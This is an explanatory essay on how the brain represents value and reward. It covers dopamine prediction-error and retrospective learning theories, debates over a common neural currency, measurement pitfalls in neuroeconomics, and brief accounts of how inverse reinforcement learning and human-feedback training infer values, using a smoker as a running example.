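# The neuroscience of human values and preferences, and what it means for teaching values to AI

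## What value, preference and reward mean, and how they are measured in the brain

Neuroscientists who study value ask how the brain weighs one thing against another, such as food against rest, or money now against more money later. Since the 1990s, much of this work has been called neuroeconomics, because it borrows its theory of choice from economics and looks for how the nervous system implements that theory. This work could also help AI researchers who are trying to build systems that learn what people value, by showing what there is to learn. But neuroscience and AI use the words "value", "preference" and "reward" to mean different things.

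A woman who has smoked for twenty years might crave a cigarette every morning, get little pleasure from it, and tell her family that she means to quit. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) estimates that 67.7% of the 28.8 million American adults who smoked in 2022 wanted to quit, 53.3% tried, and 8.8% succeeded. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) cites nicotine as a drug that people take although it is not strongly pleasurable. Not every smoker fits this description. In *The Acute Effects of a Dopamine D3 Receptor Preferring Agonist on Motivation*, dependent smokers reported liking their cigarettes more than occasional smokers did. In *The imbalance of self-reported wanting and liking is associated with the degree* (File, Petro and colleagues, 2024), which questioned 123 smokers, the excess of wanting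 over liking rose only weakly with dependence (a correlation of 0.28). Still, a person can crave cigarettes that she barely enjoys and wants to give up, and it is hard to say whether her "value" is the craving, the small pleasure or the wish to quit.

### The terms

*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (Rolls, 2025) defines a reward as anything for which an animal, including a human, will work. Rolls thinks there may be about a hundred innate rewards and punishers, such as a sweet taste, a pleasant touch or pain, each specified by different genes. Other stimuli become rewarding through association with these. Learning theorists more often use "reward" to mean the immediate signal, innate or learned, that an outcome is good or bad for the organism. This signal drives learning. A smoker receives it when nicotine reaches her brain, and after twenty years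 of smoking, the sight of the packet probably produces some of it too.

A value function looks further ahead. The term comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, and it means an estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or an action:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the situation, the r's are successive rewards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Walking to the tobacconist delivers no nicotine, but it has a high value in this sense because it leads to nicotine later. Bad outcomes count as negative rewards, so a smoker's cough next winter is also included in the sum, though heavily discounted.

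Subjective value is how much a particular option is worth to a particular person. Researchers can't observe it directly, so they infer it from choices, bids or ratings. Stott and Redish (2015), in *Representations of Value in the Brain*, list some of the factors that determine it, including the size of the reward, the chance of getting it, the delay and the effort. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, point out that researchers use the term for quantities at different stages of one calculation. Suppose a smoker is deciding whether to leave her sofa to buy a cigarette, which is worth 10 to her. If there is an even chance that the shop has closed, going out is worth 5. If staying on the sofa is worth 4, her choice depends on the difference, which is 1. A neuron's activity might track any of the numbers 10, 5 or 1, and a researcher could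 report any of them as "subjective value".

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, shown in choice or stated in words. A smoker who lights up but says she would rather not has two conflicting preferences. A preference also need not come from a value assigned to each option. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, note that someone who follows a rule of thumb may consistently choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. No set of values could produce those choices, because A would have to be worth more than itself.

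Where preferences are consistent, economists summarise them with a number, utility. An ordinal utility has only to put the options in the right order: tea 1, coffee 2, cigarette 3, though 1, 20 and 3,000 would serve equally well. In a cardinal utility the gaps carry information too, so that one can ask whether the step from coffee to cigarette is larger than the step from tea to coffee. Economists need the gaps once chance enters, as an old puzzle shows. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if that happens on toss n she wins 2ⁿ⁻¹ dollars. Each possible n adds (½)ⁿ × 2ⁿ⁻¹, or fifty cents, to the expected winnings, which are therefore infinite, and yet people will not pay even ten dollars to play. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 that the worth of money grows with its logarithm. Averaging the logarithms of the prizes makes the game equivalent to a sure two dollars. (The repair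 is imperfect: as Hayden and Niv observe, a curve that bends sharply enough to fit this game fails to fit people's other choices.)

Most economists do not care whether utility exists in the brain. Milton Friedman compared the economic agent to a skilled billiards player, who makes shots as if he had mastered geometry, even if he hasn't. Neuroeconomists generally went further and expected to find utility itself in neural activity, with all goods measured on a single scale, or "common currency". Hayden and Niv doubt that the brain contains this cardinal, all-purpose value, though they do not deny that people have preferences.

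These terms do not cover the smoker's reasons for stopping. Personal values are the broad aims, such as security, benevolence or achievement, that people use to judge actions and events. The smoker cares about her health and about seeing her grandchildren grow up. Moral values concern right and wrong and what people owe one another. She thinks it is wrong for anyone to smoke in a car with a child in it, including someone who enjoys it. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. A smoker who has no wish to stop, and so no conflict between what he wants and what he says, may still be worse off for smoking.

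### A short map

Dopamine neurons sit in the midbrain, at the top of the brainstem, and send long fibres forward to the striatum and the frontal cortex. Robinson and Berridge note that these cells often respond more strongly to a learned cue for a reward than to the reward itself. The striatum, deep in the brain, is the main input region of the basal ganglia, a set of connected nuclei that form a loop with the cortex. According to *The role of the striatum in social behavior*, some striatal neurons fire with movement, some with reward and some with both together. The lower part of the striatum, called the ventral striatum, responds to rewards and to stimuli that predict them.

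The orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) lies above the eyes. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC) is next to it, closer to the midline, though Stott and Redish warn that some papers use the two names interchangeably. Rolls holds that the OFC computes reward value and that the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner face of the frontal lobe, learns which action will obtain the reward. The amygdala, an almond-shaped cluster in each temporal lobe, became well known through experiments on conditioned fear. Rolls thinks these experiments were a poor model of human emotion, because people with amygdala damage keep most of their emotional behaviour and feelings. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, regulates hunger, thirst, body temperature and hormones, and so strongly influences whether food is a reward at a given moment.

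### What each method can show

Every brain study of value starts from behaviour, since the researcher needs a number to look for. A common procedure assumes that people choose the better option more often as the gap in value widens:

P(choose 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(Q₁ − Q₂)))

Q₁ and Q₂ are the values of the two options, and β sets how closely choice follows value. With β at 2.5 and a gap of 0.4 between the values, the subject picks the better option about 73% of the time. The researcher finds the values and the β that make the recorded choices most probable. Zheng and colleagues stress that the result depends on which model the researcher fits. The result also reflects anything else that affects the choices. Hayden and Niv mention the tendency to press the same button again and the time spent looking at each option. A researcher can count such influences as part of the value, but if value can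 change with every recent event, it explains nothing beyond what those events already explain.

Researchers can record from a single neuron by placing an electrode beside it, which detects the cell's electrical spikes to the millisecond. Stott and Redish report that several groups found cells in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) whose firing followed the subjective value of the reward on offer, independently of the sights and movements in the task. Experiments in rats mostly found OFC cells that carry expectations about particular rewards. Recordings can also show the order in which signals appear in different brain regions. Stott and Redish compare a monkey experiment with one of their own in rats, and in both, value-related signals appeared earlier in the ventral striatum than in the frontal cortex. Because the technique requires surgery, it is largely confined to animals.

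Functional MRI can be used in healthy people. It measures changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity, so it is indirect and slow, and each point in the image combines the activity of a great many neurons. Unlike electrodes, it can cover the whole brain at once.

Recording and scanning both yield correlations, so researchers test whether a region is necessary for a behaviour by studying animals or patients in whom it no longer works. Stott and Redish write that rats with lesions of the ventral striatum have trouble whenever they must compare values, while the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) seems to matter only when the flavour or identity of the reward does. Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021) similarly argue that the OFC is not necessary for simple choices whose values the animal has experienced directly. A region can therefore carry a value signal even when the task does not require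 that region. Lesion results can also mislead, because other regions may take over the lost function or the damage may cut fibres that were only passing through.

Stimulation experiments test whether changing brain activity changes behaviour. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which stimulating dopamine pathways made rats pursue and eat food more eagerly. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, electrically stimulated the OFC to test whether it takes part in comparing options. Artificial currents do not imitate natural firing, so a disrupted choice is good evidence that the region takes part but weaker evidence about what its neurons normally compute.

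### Why a correlation with value is not proof of a value signal

Rewards matter to animals, so they change many kinds of brain activity at once. Wallis and Rich (2011), in *Challenges of Interpreting Frontal Neurons during Value-Based Decision-Making*, warn that, as a result, many signals outside the decision process can correlate with reward value. O'Doherty (2014), in *The problem with value*, lists several things such signals may reflect, including the identity of the outcome, the body's preparations for it, and attention. Stott and Redish point out that even cells in the primary visual cortex respond to reward, though few people consider that area central to valuation.

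Salience, the power of a stimulus to command attention, is especially hard to distinguish from value. If an experiment uses only pleasant things, the two correlate perfectly, as *Disentangling neural representations of value and salience in the human brain* (2014) notes. Including punishments makes it possible to separate them, because a painful shock is highly salient but has negative value. In *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category during anticipation of rewards and punishments*, participants rated how pleasant each cue was, with 5 as the neutral point. The researchers used the rating as the measure of value and its squared distance from 5 as the measure of salience, so ratings of 2 and 8 differ in value but have the same salience, 9. With salience held constant, the signal in the OFC on both sides, and in part of the left parietal cortex, still rose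 with value.

Slow drift is a subtler trap. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, examined the widespread claim that neurons in the striatum encode action values, the expected reward of each available action. They simulated a learner who chooses between two actions and updates the value of the chosen one after each trial:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

After each reward, the learned value of an action moves toward the reward received by a fraction α of the difference between them, where α is the learning rate. At α = 0.1, a reward of 1 moves a value of 0.5 to 0.55. Researchers simulated 20,000 neurons unrelated to the task, whose firing rates changed by a small random step on each trial. The standard test classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, when chance should have produced slightly under 10%. It had also identified 42% of simulated neurons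 that did encode action values. The test wrongly treats trials as independent. Learned values and the simulated firing rates both change slowly from trial to trial, and two slowly changing series often seem to move together by accident.

Published studies had reported action-value signals in about 12 to 40% of striatal neurons. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied a stricter test to earlier recordings from the basal ganglia, they could not detect the signal. They also showed that a neuron that tracks the probability of an action can be mistaken for an action-value neuron, even in a learner that computes no action values. They concluded only that better experiments are needed to establish whether the striatum represents action values. A reply, *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, argues that the signals are real but acknowledges that slow fluctuation makes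 them hard to demonstrate rigorously.

A related mistake is reverse inference, in which a researcher sees activity in a brain region and concludes that the mental process usually associated with it was under way. The inference is weaker the more often the region is active without that process. Suppose, using invented figures, that the ventral striatum responds in 80% of cases where a person wants something and in 40% of cases where the person does not. If the two cases were equally likely beforehand, a response raises the probability of wanting to two thirds, which is useful evidence but far from a reading of the person's desires. The smoker's brain would be even harder to interpret. *Cigarette Cravings, Impulsivity, and the Brain* summarises a meta-analysis in which smoking cues produced their main clusters of activity in the visual, cingulate, prefrontal and temporal cortex, and only smaller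 ones in the insula and the dorsal striatum. Her visual cortex would respond strongly to a picture of a cigarette, but that alone would not show that she wanted one.

### How AI systems learn values from people

Value learning is the attempt to build AI systems that infer what people value from data and act accordingly. The data are usually people's behaviour or judgements rather than brain signals, and the mathematics is similar to that used in neuroeconomics.

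Inverse reinforcement learning begins with a record of behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, under which that behaviour would make sense. Ordinary reinforcement learning begins with the reward function and searches for the behaviour that gets the most reward. A usual assumption in the inverse case is that people take actions with higher long-run value more often, by a rule like the choice formula above. The algorithm then looks for the rewards that make the recorded actions most probable. Many reward functions will fit the same behaviour. For instance, if every outcome scores zero, all actions are equally good and any behaviour is optimal. The designer has to rule out such solutions with further assumptions, including some about how and when people err.

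In reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to train chatbots, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Engineers then fit a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 is 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))). This is the earlier choice formula, with scores in place of action values and β set to 1. Only differences in score matter, so adding 100 to every answer's score does not change the probability. The engineers then use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The score is a reward for the chatbot, since it drives learning, and it summarises stated preferences pooled across many raters.

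The smoker could supply data to either method. An inverse reinforcement learning algorithm trained on her morning behavior, under the assumption that she mostly does what she judges best, would assign a high reward to cigarettes. But if she were asked to compare two replies to a request for advice about smoking, she might well choose the one that helped her quit.

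## How dopamine signals teach the brain what to expect

An animal has to learn its value function from experience. The simple rule in Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's simulation moves an action's value toward each reward as it arrives, but it doesn't raise the value of the early steps in a longer sequence. A smoker who learned only this way would never come to value the walk to the tobacconist.

Psychologists knew that learning depends on surprise before they had a good formula for it. In the 1960s, Leon Kamin trained rats to expect an outcome after a cue, then added a new cue alongside the old one. The rats learned little or nothing about the new cue, although the outcome followed it every time. As Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) explain in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, this effect, called blocking, showed that animals learn very little from an outcome they already expect.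 In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner put the idea into an equation, but their model treated each trial as a single unit, with no time passing within it. The computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto removed this limit in the 1980s with temporal-difference learning, which programmers later used to build master-level backgammon and chess programs.

### The temporal-difference rule

As the learner moves from one situation to the next, it computes an error:

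δ = r + γV(next) − V(current)

Here r is the reward received on this step. V(current) is the value the learner had given to the situation it is leaving, and V(next) is the value of the one it is entering. As before, γ is the discount on later rewards. The sum r + γV(next) is a slightly better estimate of what the current situation was worth, because it includes one more step of real experience. The error δ, the reward prediction error, is positive when things go better than expected and negative when they go worse. The learner then corrects the old value by a fraction α of the error:

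V(current) ← V(current) + αδ

Suppose a tone sounds at unpredictable times and a drop of juice worth 1 follows it. The learning rate α is 0.5, and γ is 1, so rewards are not discounted. The tone starts with a value of 0, and nothing of value follows the juice. On the first trial, the error at the juice is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the tone's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the tone already predicts half the juice's value, so the error is 0.5 and the tone's value rises to 0.75. On the third trial, the error is 0.25 and the tone's value rises to 0.875.

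An error also occurs when the tone starts. The animal expects nothing in particular just before the tone, so the error equals the value the tone has acquired so far. If the experimenter withholds the juice on the fourth trial, the error when the juice was due is 0 + 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the tone loses half its value.

| Trial | Error when the tone starts | Error when the juice is due | Tone's value afterwards |
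|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

Value can also pass backwards along a chain of events. If a light had come on before the tone on the fourth trial, the tone would have produced an error of 0.875, and the light's value would have risen to 0.4375 even though no juice came. In the same way, a walk can acquire value if it leads to a shop and then to a cigarette. The rule also works for actions. *Learning to select actions shapes recurrent dynamics in the corticostriatal system* fits animals' choices with a version that replaces V(next) with the value of the best action available next.

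### Dopamine neurons and the prediction error

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in monkeys fire in almost exactly this pattern. According to Dudhabhate and Costa, 55 to 80% of the recorded neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. Their firing did not change when a fully expected reward arrived, and it fell when an expected reward failed to come. In the example, these responses correspond to the error of 1 at the first drop of juice, the later errors at the tone, and the error of −0.875 on the fourth trial. The three researchers proposed that the brain carries out something like temporal-difference learning, with dopamine as the error signal. This proposal also explains the strong responses to learned cues that Robinson and Berridge noted.

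Other researchers have since found similar signals in several species, using several recording methods. They have also tested whether the signal causes learning. Steinberg and colleagues used Kamin's blocking procedure, in which rats should learn nothing about the added cue. They used optogenetics to make the rats' dopamine neurons sensitive to light. When they stimulated those neurons with light, the rats did learn about the cue. Briefly silencing dopamine neurons had the opposite effect, as if the outcome had been disappointing.

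Not all dopamine neurons behave this way. The pattern is clearest in the mesolimbic pathway, which runs from the ventral tegmental area in the midbrain to the ventral striatum, especially the nucleus accumbens. Even there, researchers found in 2013 that dopamine climbs steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the standard theory implies no error in that case. Researchers still dispute whether these ramps reflect learning or motivation. The theory can accommodate the ramps with a small change, which is to assume that value rises ever more steeply near the goal. If value goes from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, for example, the successive errors without discounting are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, which also climb.

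Learning without any reward is harder to explain with the temporal-difference theory. An animal can learn that one neutral cue follows another, and experiments suggest that dopamine contributes to this learning. But r and both values in the formula are zero in this case, so the error is zero and the theory predicts no learning. Some dopamine neurons also respond when one reward replaces another of similar worth. These findings have led some researchers to propose that dopamine signals errors in many kinds of prediction, including predictions of value. Dudhabhate and Costa expect the field either to improve the theory substantially or to abandon it.

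An animal's expectations also depend on which features of the world it has learned to use. Liebana, Laffere and colleagues (2025), in *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories*, trained 40 mice to turn a wheel one way if a striped pattern appeared on the left of a screen and the other way if it appeared on the right. Thirty reached 70% accuracy, after a median of 19 days. Some learned a response to each side. Others learned a response to one side only and made the opposite choice whenever that pattern was absent, which worked equally well. Dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum rose when a mouse saw a pattern it had learned to use, but not when a one-sided mouse saw the pattern it ignored, even when the mouse was just as likely to earn water on those trials. A prediction error calculated from every useful cue in the task would therefore not have matched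 what the one-sided mice were predicting.

### Predicting a range of rewards

A single value also loses information. A sure reward of 5 and an even chance of 1 or 9 have the same average, but few people would consider them equivalent. Some AI systems therefore use distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates how likely each possible reward is. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) present the link between this method and dopamine as a product of exchange between neuroscience and AI. They and their colleagues had looked for signs of distributional reinforcement learning in recordings from mouse dopamine neurons.

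The method needs only a small change to the learning rule. Imagine three cells, each with its own prediction, in an animal that receives a reward of 1 or 9 with equal chance. A cell that weights good and bad surprises equally settles at a prediction of 5. A cell that weights good surprises three times as heavily settles at 7, where a good surprise of 2, tripled, balances a bad surprise of 6. A cell that weights bad surprises three times as heavily settles at 3. A reward of 4 would then be higher than the third cell's prediction and lower than the other two. If the reward were always 5, all three cells would settle at 5, so the spread of their predictions distinguishes the gamble from the certain reward.

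The mouse neurons differed in these ways, according to the summary in *Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning*. Each neuron had its own weighting of good and bad surprises and its own reversal point, the reward size at which its response changed from a decrease to an increase. The two properties were correlated across neurons, and the researchers could reconstruct the distribution of rewards from the population's responses. The recordings did not show how the neurons come to differ. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports a similar pattern in single neurons of the primate anterior cingulate cortex. These results extend the prediction-error theory rather than overturn it, since each cell still compares the outcome with a prediction.

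### The case for learning backwards

Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, reject the prediction-error account of dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. They propose that animals learn by looking back from a reward to what came before it. An animal meets far more cues than rewards, so looking for the cause of each reward takes less effort than predicting what follows each cue. They call their model ANCCR (pronounced "anchor"), short for adjusted net contingency for causal relations.

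In this model the animal first estimates p(c|r), the proportion of rewards that a cue c preceded, and compares it with what chance would produce. It then uses Bayes' rule to work out how often a reward follows the cue:

p(r|c) = p(c|r) × p(r)/p(c)

Suppose that in an hour an animal hears ten tones, each followed by a drop of juice, and also receives ten drops without a tone. A tone preceded half the drops, so p(c|r), the probability that the cue came before a given reward, is 0.5. Drops were twice as common as tones, so multiplying 0.5 by 2 gives the probability that juice follows a tone, which is 1. In this account, dopamine marks events whose causes are worth learning, including rewards and cues that have become important because they lead to rewards.

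In simulations, ANCCR reproduces blocking and several other results that researchers had taken as evidence for prediction errors. Jeong and colleagues therefore ran eleven tests in which the two theories make different predictions, measuring dopamine in the nucleus accumbens of mice with a fluorescent sensor. In one test, mice that had never been in an experiment received drops of sugar solution at random, about every 12 seconds. If dopamine carries a prediction error, the response should be largest at first and then shrink a little as the mice come to expect sugar in that place. Instead, it grew in every mouse. The mice licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need time to learn that sugar was good.

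In another test, the researchers stopped giving sugar after a tone that had predicted it. The mice stopped licking in anticipation, but the tone kept raising dopamine well after that, whereas the usual theory implies that the signal should fade along with the tone's value. The researchers also trained mice on a sequence of two cues and a reward while suppressing dopamine from the second cue until the reward. Their temporal-difference model predicted that the mice would not learn, but all of them did. Jeong and colleagues concede that the temporal-difference model might fit these results if the task were divided into situations differently. But they object that researchers currently have so much freedom in choosing how to divide it that no experiment could prove the theory wrong.

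### Learning rates and the time between rewards

In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played a quarter-second tone to thirsty mice and then gave them sugar water. Groups of mice with a longer gap between one reward and the next tone needed far fewer trials to begin licking in response to the tone, a pattern that the usual theory does not predict.

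| Gap between trials | Average trials needed to learn |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 |
| 60 seconds | 94 |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 |

The number of trials multiplied by the gap is between about 5,000 and 5,700 seconds in every row. When the gap was ten times longer, mice needed about a tenth as many trials, so the total training time hardly changed. The dopamine response to the tone followed the same rule, appearing after 36 trials with a 60-second gap and 3.6 trials with a 600-second gap. In a version with electric shocks, tripling the time between shocks cut the number of pairings needed to about a third. The rule held less well at one-hour gaps, where mice learned in 3.6 trials instead of the 1.3 that strict proportionality would have given.

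Longer gaps also mean fewer rewards a day, so the mice might have been hungrier for each one, or might have had more nights to consolidate what they learned. To check, Burke and colleagues gave one group only six trials a day at 60-second gaps. Those mice learned as slowly per trial as the ordinary 60-second group. Extra tones between widely spaced trials made little difference. The researchers then rewarded only half of the tones in a 60-second group, which lengthened the time between rewards but not between tones. The mice that learned did so after 45 rewards, about half the usual number. The spacing of rewards, rather than of cues, therefore seems to set the learning rate.

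ANCCR implies such a rule. The model updates p(c|r) only when a reward arrives, but it updates the ratio p(r)/p(c) continuously. Both estimates must cover the same stretch of past experience, so if rewards come a tenth as often, each reward has to change p(c|r) ten times as much. In the temporal-difference rule, α is a free parameter that need not depend on time. Burke and colleagues found that a temporal-difference model whose learning rate they scaled by hand fitted the behaviour almost as well as ANCCR, scoring 352.7 against 347.2 on a measure where lower is better. However, the scaled model still predicted longer training at wider gaps, and it did not correctly predict the eventual size of the dopamine response to the tone.

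The usual theory also does not easily explain when dopamine starts to dip at a missing reward. On the fourth trial of the juice example, the positive error at the tone and the negative error at the missing juice are the same size because both come from the tone's value, so they should grow together. But in the mice that received a reward half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after an average of 25 unrewarded trials and began to dip at the missing reward only after 107. Burke and colleagues accept that a modified theory, in which animals first learn that a reward will come and later learn when, might explain the delay.

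### The case for the prediction error

The retrospective model also faces contrary evidence. In *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning* (2025), Qian and colleagues gave mice extra rewards beyond those that followed a trained cue. Licking and dopamine responses to the trained cue fell when the extra rewards were unsignalled, but neither changed when another cue signalled them. The trained cue precedes a smaller share of all rewards in both cases, so the simple form of ANCCR implies a drop in both cases. A temporal-difference model can explain the different results if it represents the interval between trials suitably.

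*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, a reply in defence of ANCCR, suggests that mice treat two cues for the same reward as partly interchangeable. Every reward in the signalled condition would then still follow either the original cue or one that mice partly equate with it, which would protect the original association. This is plausible but is an added assumption, much like the opposing account's assumption that the brain represents intervals in a suitable way.

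In the preprint *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*, Campbell, Ra and colleagues (2025) looked for the neural circuit behind this kind of learning. They presented mice with an odour and then, on 75% of trials, stimulated dopamine fibres in the nucleus accumbens with light instead of giving a reward. Over days of training, dopamine began to rise at the odour and to dip when the stimulation did not come. Both changes were small, about 5% of the response to unexpected water. D1 neurons, a group of cells in the striatum, also became more responsive to the odour. Their activity looked like a value, V, in that it rose in anticipation of the stimulation but did not respond to the stimulation itself.

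The researchers then stimulated D1 neurons directly in seven different patterns. Dopamine jumped when the stimulation began, dipped when it ended, and settled slightly below its normal level while it held steady. The temporal-difference formula gives the same three results. A sudden rise in value produces a positive error and a sudden fall a negative one, while a constant value of 1 with γ at 0.9 gives 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. If dopamine tracked only changes in value, it would have returned to its normal level during steady stimulation. The neurons' responses implied a γ of about 0.53 per second, so a reward one second away counts for roughly half as much as an immediate one. Earlier estimates from mice include one close to this (0.56) and one well above it (about 0.9). At 0.53, a reward ten seconds away would count for less than 0.2% of its full value, though Campbell and colleagues suggest that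 cells with different discounts might together produce more patient behaviour.

Because this stimulation was artificial, the researchers also tested mice with real water. Temporarily silencing part of the nucleus accumbens increased the dopamine response to predicted water, left the response to unpredicted water unchanged, and reduced the response to the cue. This is what should happen if the region supplies the expectation that the brain subtracts from the reward.

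The circuit and the timing rule may be compatible. A circuit that computes the prediction error, δ, does not determine the learning rate, α, so the brain might calculate a temporal-difference error and let the spacing of rewards decide how much to learn from it. Burke and colleagues would call this ad hoc, because temporal-difference learning updates at every moment, not only when rewards arrive. The late dips and the growing response to sugar would also still need explaining. For now, the prediction-error theory better explains the circuit, while the retrospective theory better explains how quickly animals learn.

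### What the theory takes for granted

Even if the prediction-error theory is right, it explains only how expectations change. The formula takes the reward r as a given number and works equally well whatever the reward is. Experimenters usually ensure in advance that the animals will value the reward, as Burke and colleagues did by keeping their mice thirsty. The retrospective theory has the same limitation, because Jeong and colleagues assume that some stimuli are "innately meaningful" and ask how other stimuli acquire meaning from them.

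Campbell and colleagues' experiment shows that the learning process puts few limits on what it learns from. The light pulses gave the mice no food or water, yet the mice came to make more anticipatory facial movements after an odour that predicted the pulses than after one that did not. Addiction may involve the same weakness. In one proposal, which Dudhabhate and Costa describe as contested, drugs produce a prediction error that expectation never cancels. If each cigarette caused an error of at least 0.2 however well the smoker expected it, then at a learning rate of 0.5 the value her brain assigned to smoking would rise by at least 0.1 every time, without limit. Her brain would be following the learning rule correctly, but the value it learned would not indicate whether smoking was good for her.

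## Whether the brain uses a single scale of value

The reward in the temporal-difference rule is a single number, but an animal's rewards are things like food, water, warmth and company. Many neuroeconomists think that the brain puts all of these on one scale to choose between them. According to this common-currency hypothesis, the brain gives each option x a number v(x), which measures what x is worth to this animal at this moment and does not depend on the alternatives. The brain then compares the numbers, and the animal usually takes the option with the largest. The scale also has to be cardinal, so that the brain can weigh gambles.

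The argument for the hypothesis has four premises:

1. People and other animals trade unlike goods against one another.
2. Consistent trading requires a single scale.
3. Some neural activity tracks such a scale.
4. Disturbing that activity changes choices.

The second premise is weaker than it looks. If an animal's choices are consistent enough, an observer can find numbers that fit them, but the animal may be like Friedman's billiards player and choose only as if it had a scale. Stott and Redish call the single scale a "central axiom" of economic models of choice, which means economists assume it. The case for a scale in the brain therefore depends mostly on neural evidence.

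### Exchange rates between juices and pellets

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published an influential experiment in which monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. A monkey might prefer juice A drop for drop but switch to juice B when it could have enough of it. Ballesta and colleagues later used a version that showed the two offers one after the other. Apart from a term for the order of the offers, their description of the monkeys' choices amounts to this:

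P(choose B) = Φ(η × ln(q/ρ))

Here q is the number of drops of B offered for each drop of A. The exchange rate ρ is the q at which the monkey is indifferent, and η measures how sharply its choices change around that point. The function Φ turns any number into a probability, with zero giving 50%. A monkey with ρ = 3 and η = 2 would choose four drops of B over one of A about 72% of the time. With the same exchange rate but η = 1, it would do so about 61% of the time.

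Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, used a similar task for rats, with food pellets in six flavours, including bacon, banana and chocolate. The exchange rates between flavours ranged from 1:1 to more than 8:1 and were roughly consistent with one another. For example, if a rat treated one banana pellet as worth two bacon pellets, and one bacon pellet as worth 1.5 grain pellets, it would treat one banana pellet as worth about three grain pellets. Separate rules of thumb for each pair of flavours would produce this pattern only by accident, so this is good evidence that rats choose as if they had a single scale of value, at least for pellets.

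### Signals that follow value

Padoa-Schioppa's group found three kinds of cell in the orbitofrontal cortex (OFC) of monkeys choosing between juices. Offer value cells track the value of one offer, chosen value cells track the value of the offer the monkey takes, and chosen juice cells track which juice it takes. A circuit that compares values would take the offer values as input and produce the chosen juice and its value as output. The group therefore suspects that the comparison takes place within the OFC.

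*Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* summarises an experiment by Chib and colleagues in which activity in one part of the vmPFC followed what people would pay for snacks, trinkets and money alike. The same review describes two meta-analyses of human brain scans. Clithero and Rangel (2014) concluded that the brain has a core valuation system. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) distinguished regions that follow value from regions that follow salience, which is how much an option matters, whether it is good or bad. *Distributed neural representation of saliency controlled value and category* reports scans of 18 people in which vmPFC activity followed value but not salience, while activity in the ventral striatum followed both.

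Several goods can activate the same brain region without sharing a scale of value. If the vmPFC contained separate but closely mixed sets of neurons for food and money, a scanner might show much the same thing. Shuster and Levy (2018), in *Common Sense in Choice*, ran a more demanding test. Their participants chose between a safe option and a lottery that they either saw on a screen or heard read aloud. A classifier trained to estimate a lottery's value from brain activity on the visual trials also worked on the spoken ones, and vice versa. The pattern for value was therefore partly independent of the sense involved, although the risky option was a lottery in both cases.

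The vmPFC is also active when people are not choosing anything. *A Coordinate-Based Meta-Analysis of Overlaps in Regional Specialization and Functional Connectivity* (Acikalin, Gorgolewski and Poldrack, 2017) pooled results from 466 scanning experiments. The network for subjective value overlapped considerably with the default mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people have no task to do. The overlap included the central vmPFC and other areas. A response in these shared areas could reflect value, or some more general process that valuable things trigger.

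### Testing neurons against an axiom

An axiom of economic theory provides a stricter test than correlation. Suppose an animal prefers A to B and B to C. The continuity axiom requires that, for some probability p between 0 and 1, the animal is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise:

p·A + (1 − p)·C ~ B

Suppose A is 0.6 ml of juice, B is 0.3 ml and C is almost nothing. If a monkey is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise when p is 0.4, an observer can set the value of C at 0 and the value of A at 1, which puts B at 0.4. Indifference points therefore turn a ranking into a cardinal scale. A monkey that cared only about the average amount of juice would need a p of about 0.5, so this one likes risk. The continuity axiom fails if one outcome is infinitely better or worse than another, as it would be for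 someone who would not accept any risk of death, however small, for any amount of money.

*Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* (Grabenhorst, Schultz and Ferrari-Toniolo, 2026) tested whether the choices and amygdala neurons of two monkeys satisfied that axiom. The monkeys' choices satisfied it. As the odds improved, both animals gradually shifted from the safe reward to the gamble. Both also accepted gambles whose average payoff was smaller than the safe reward.

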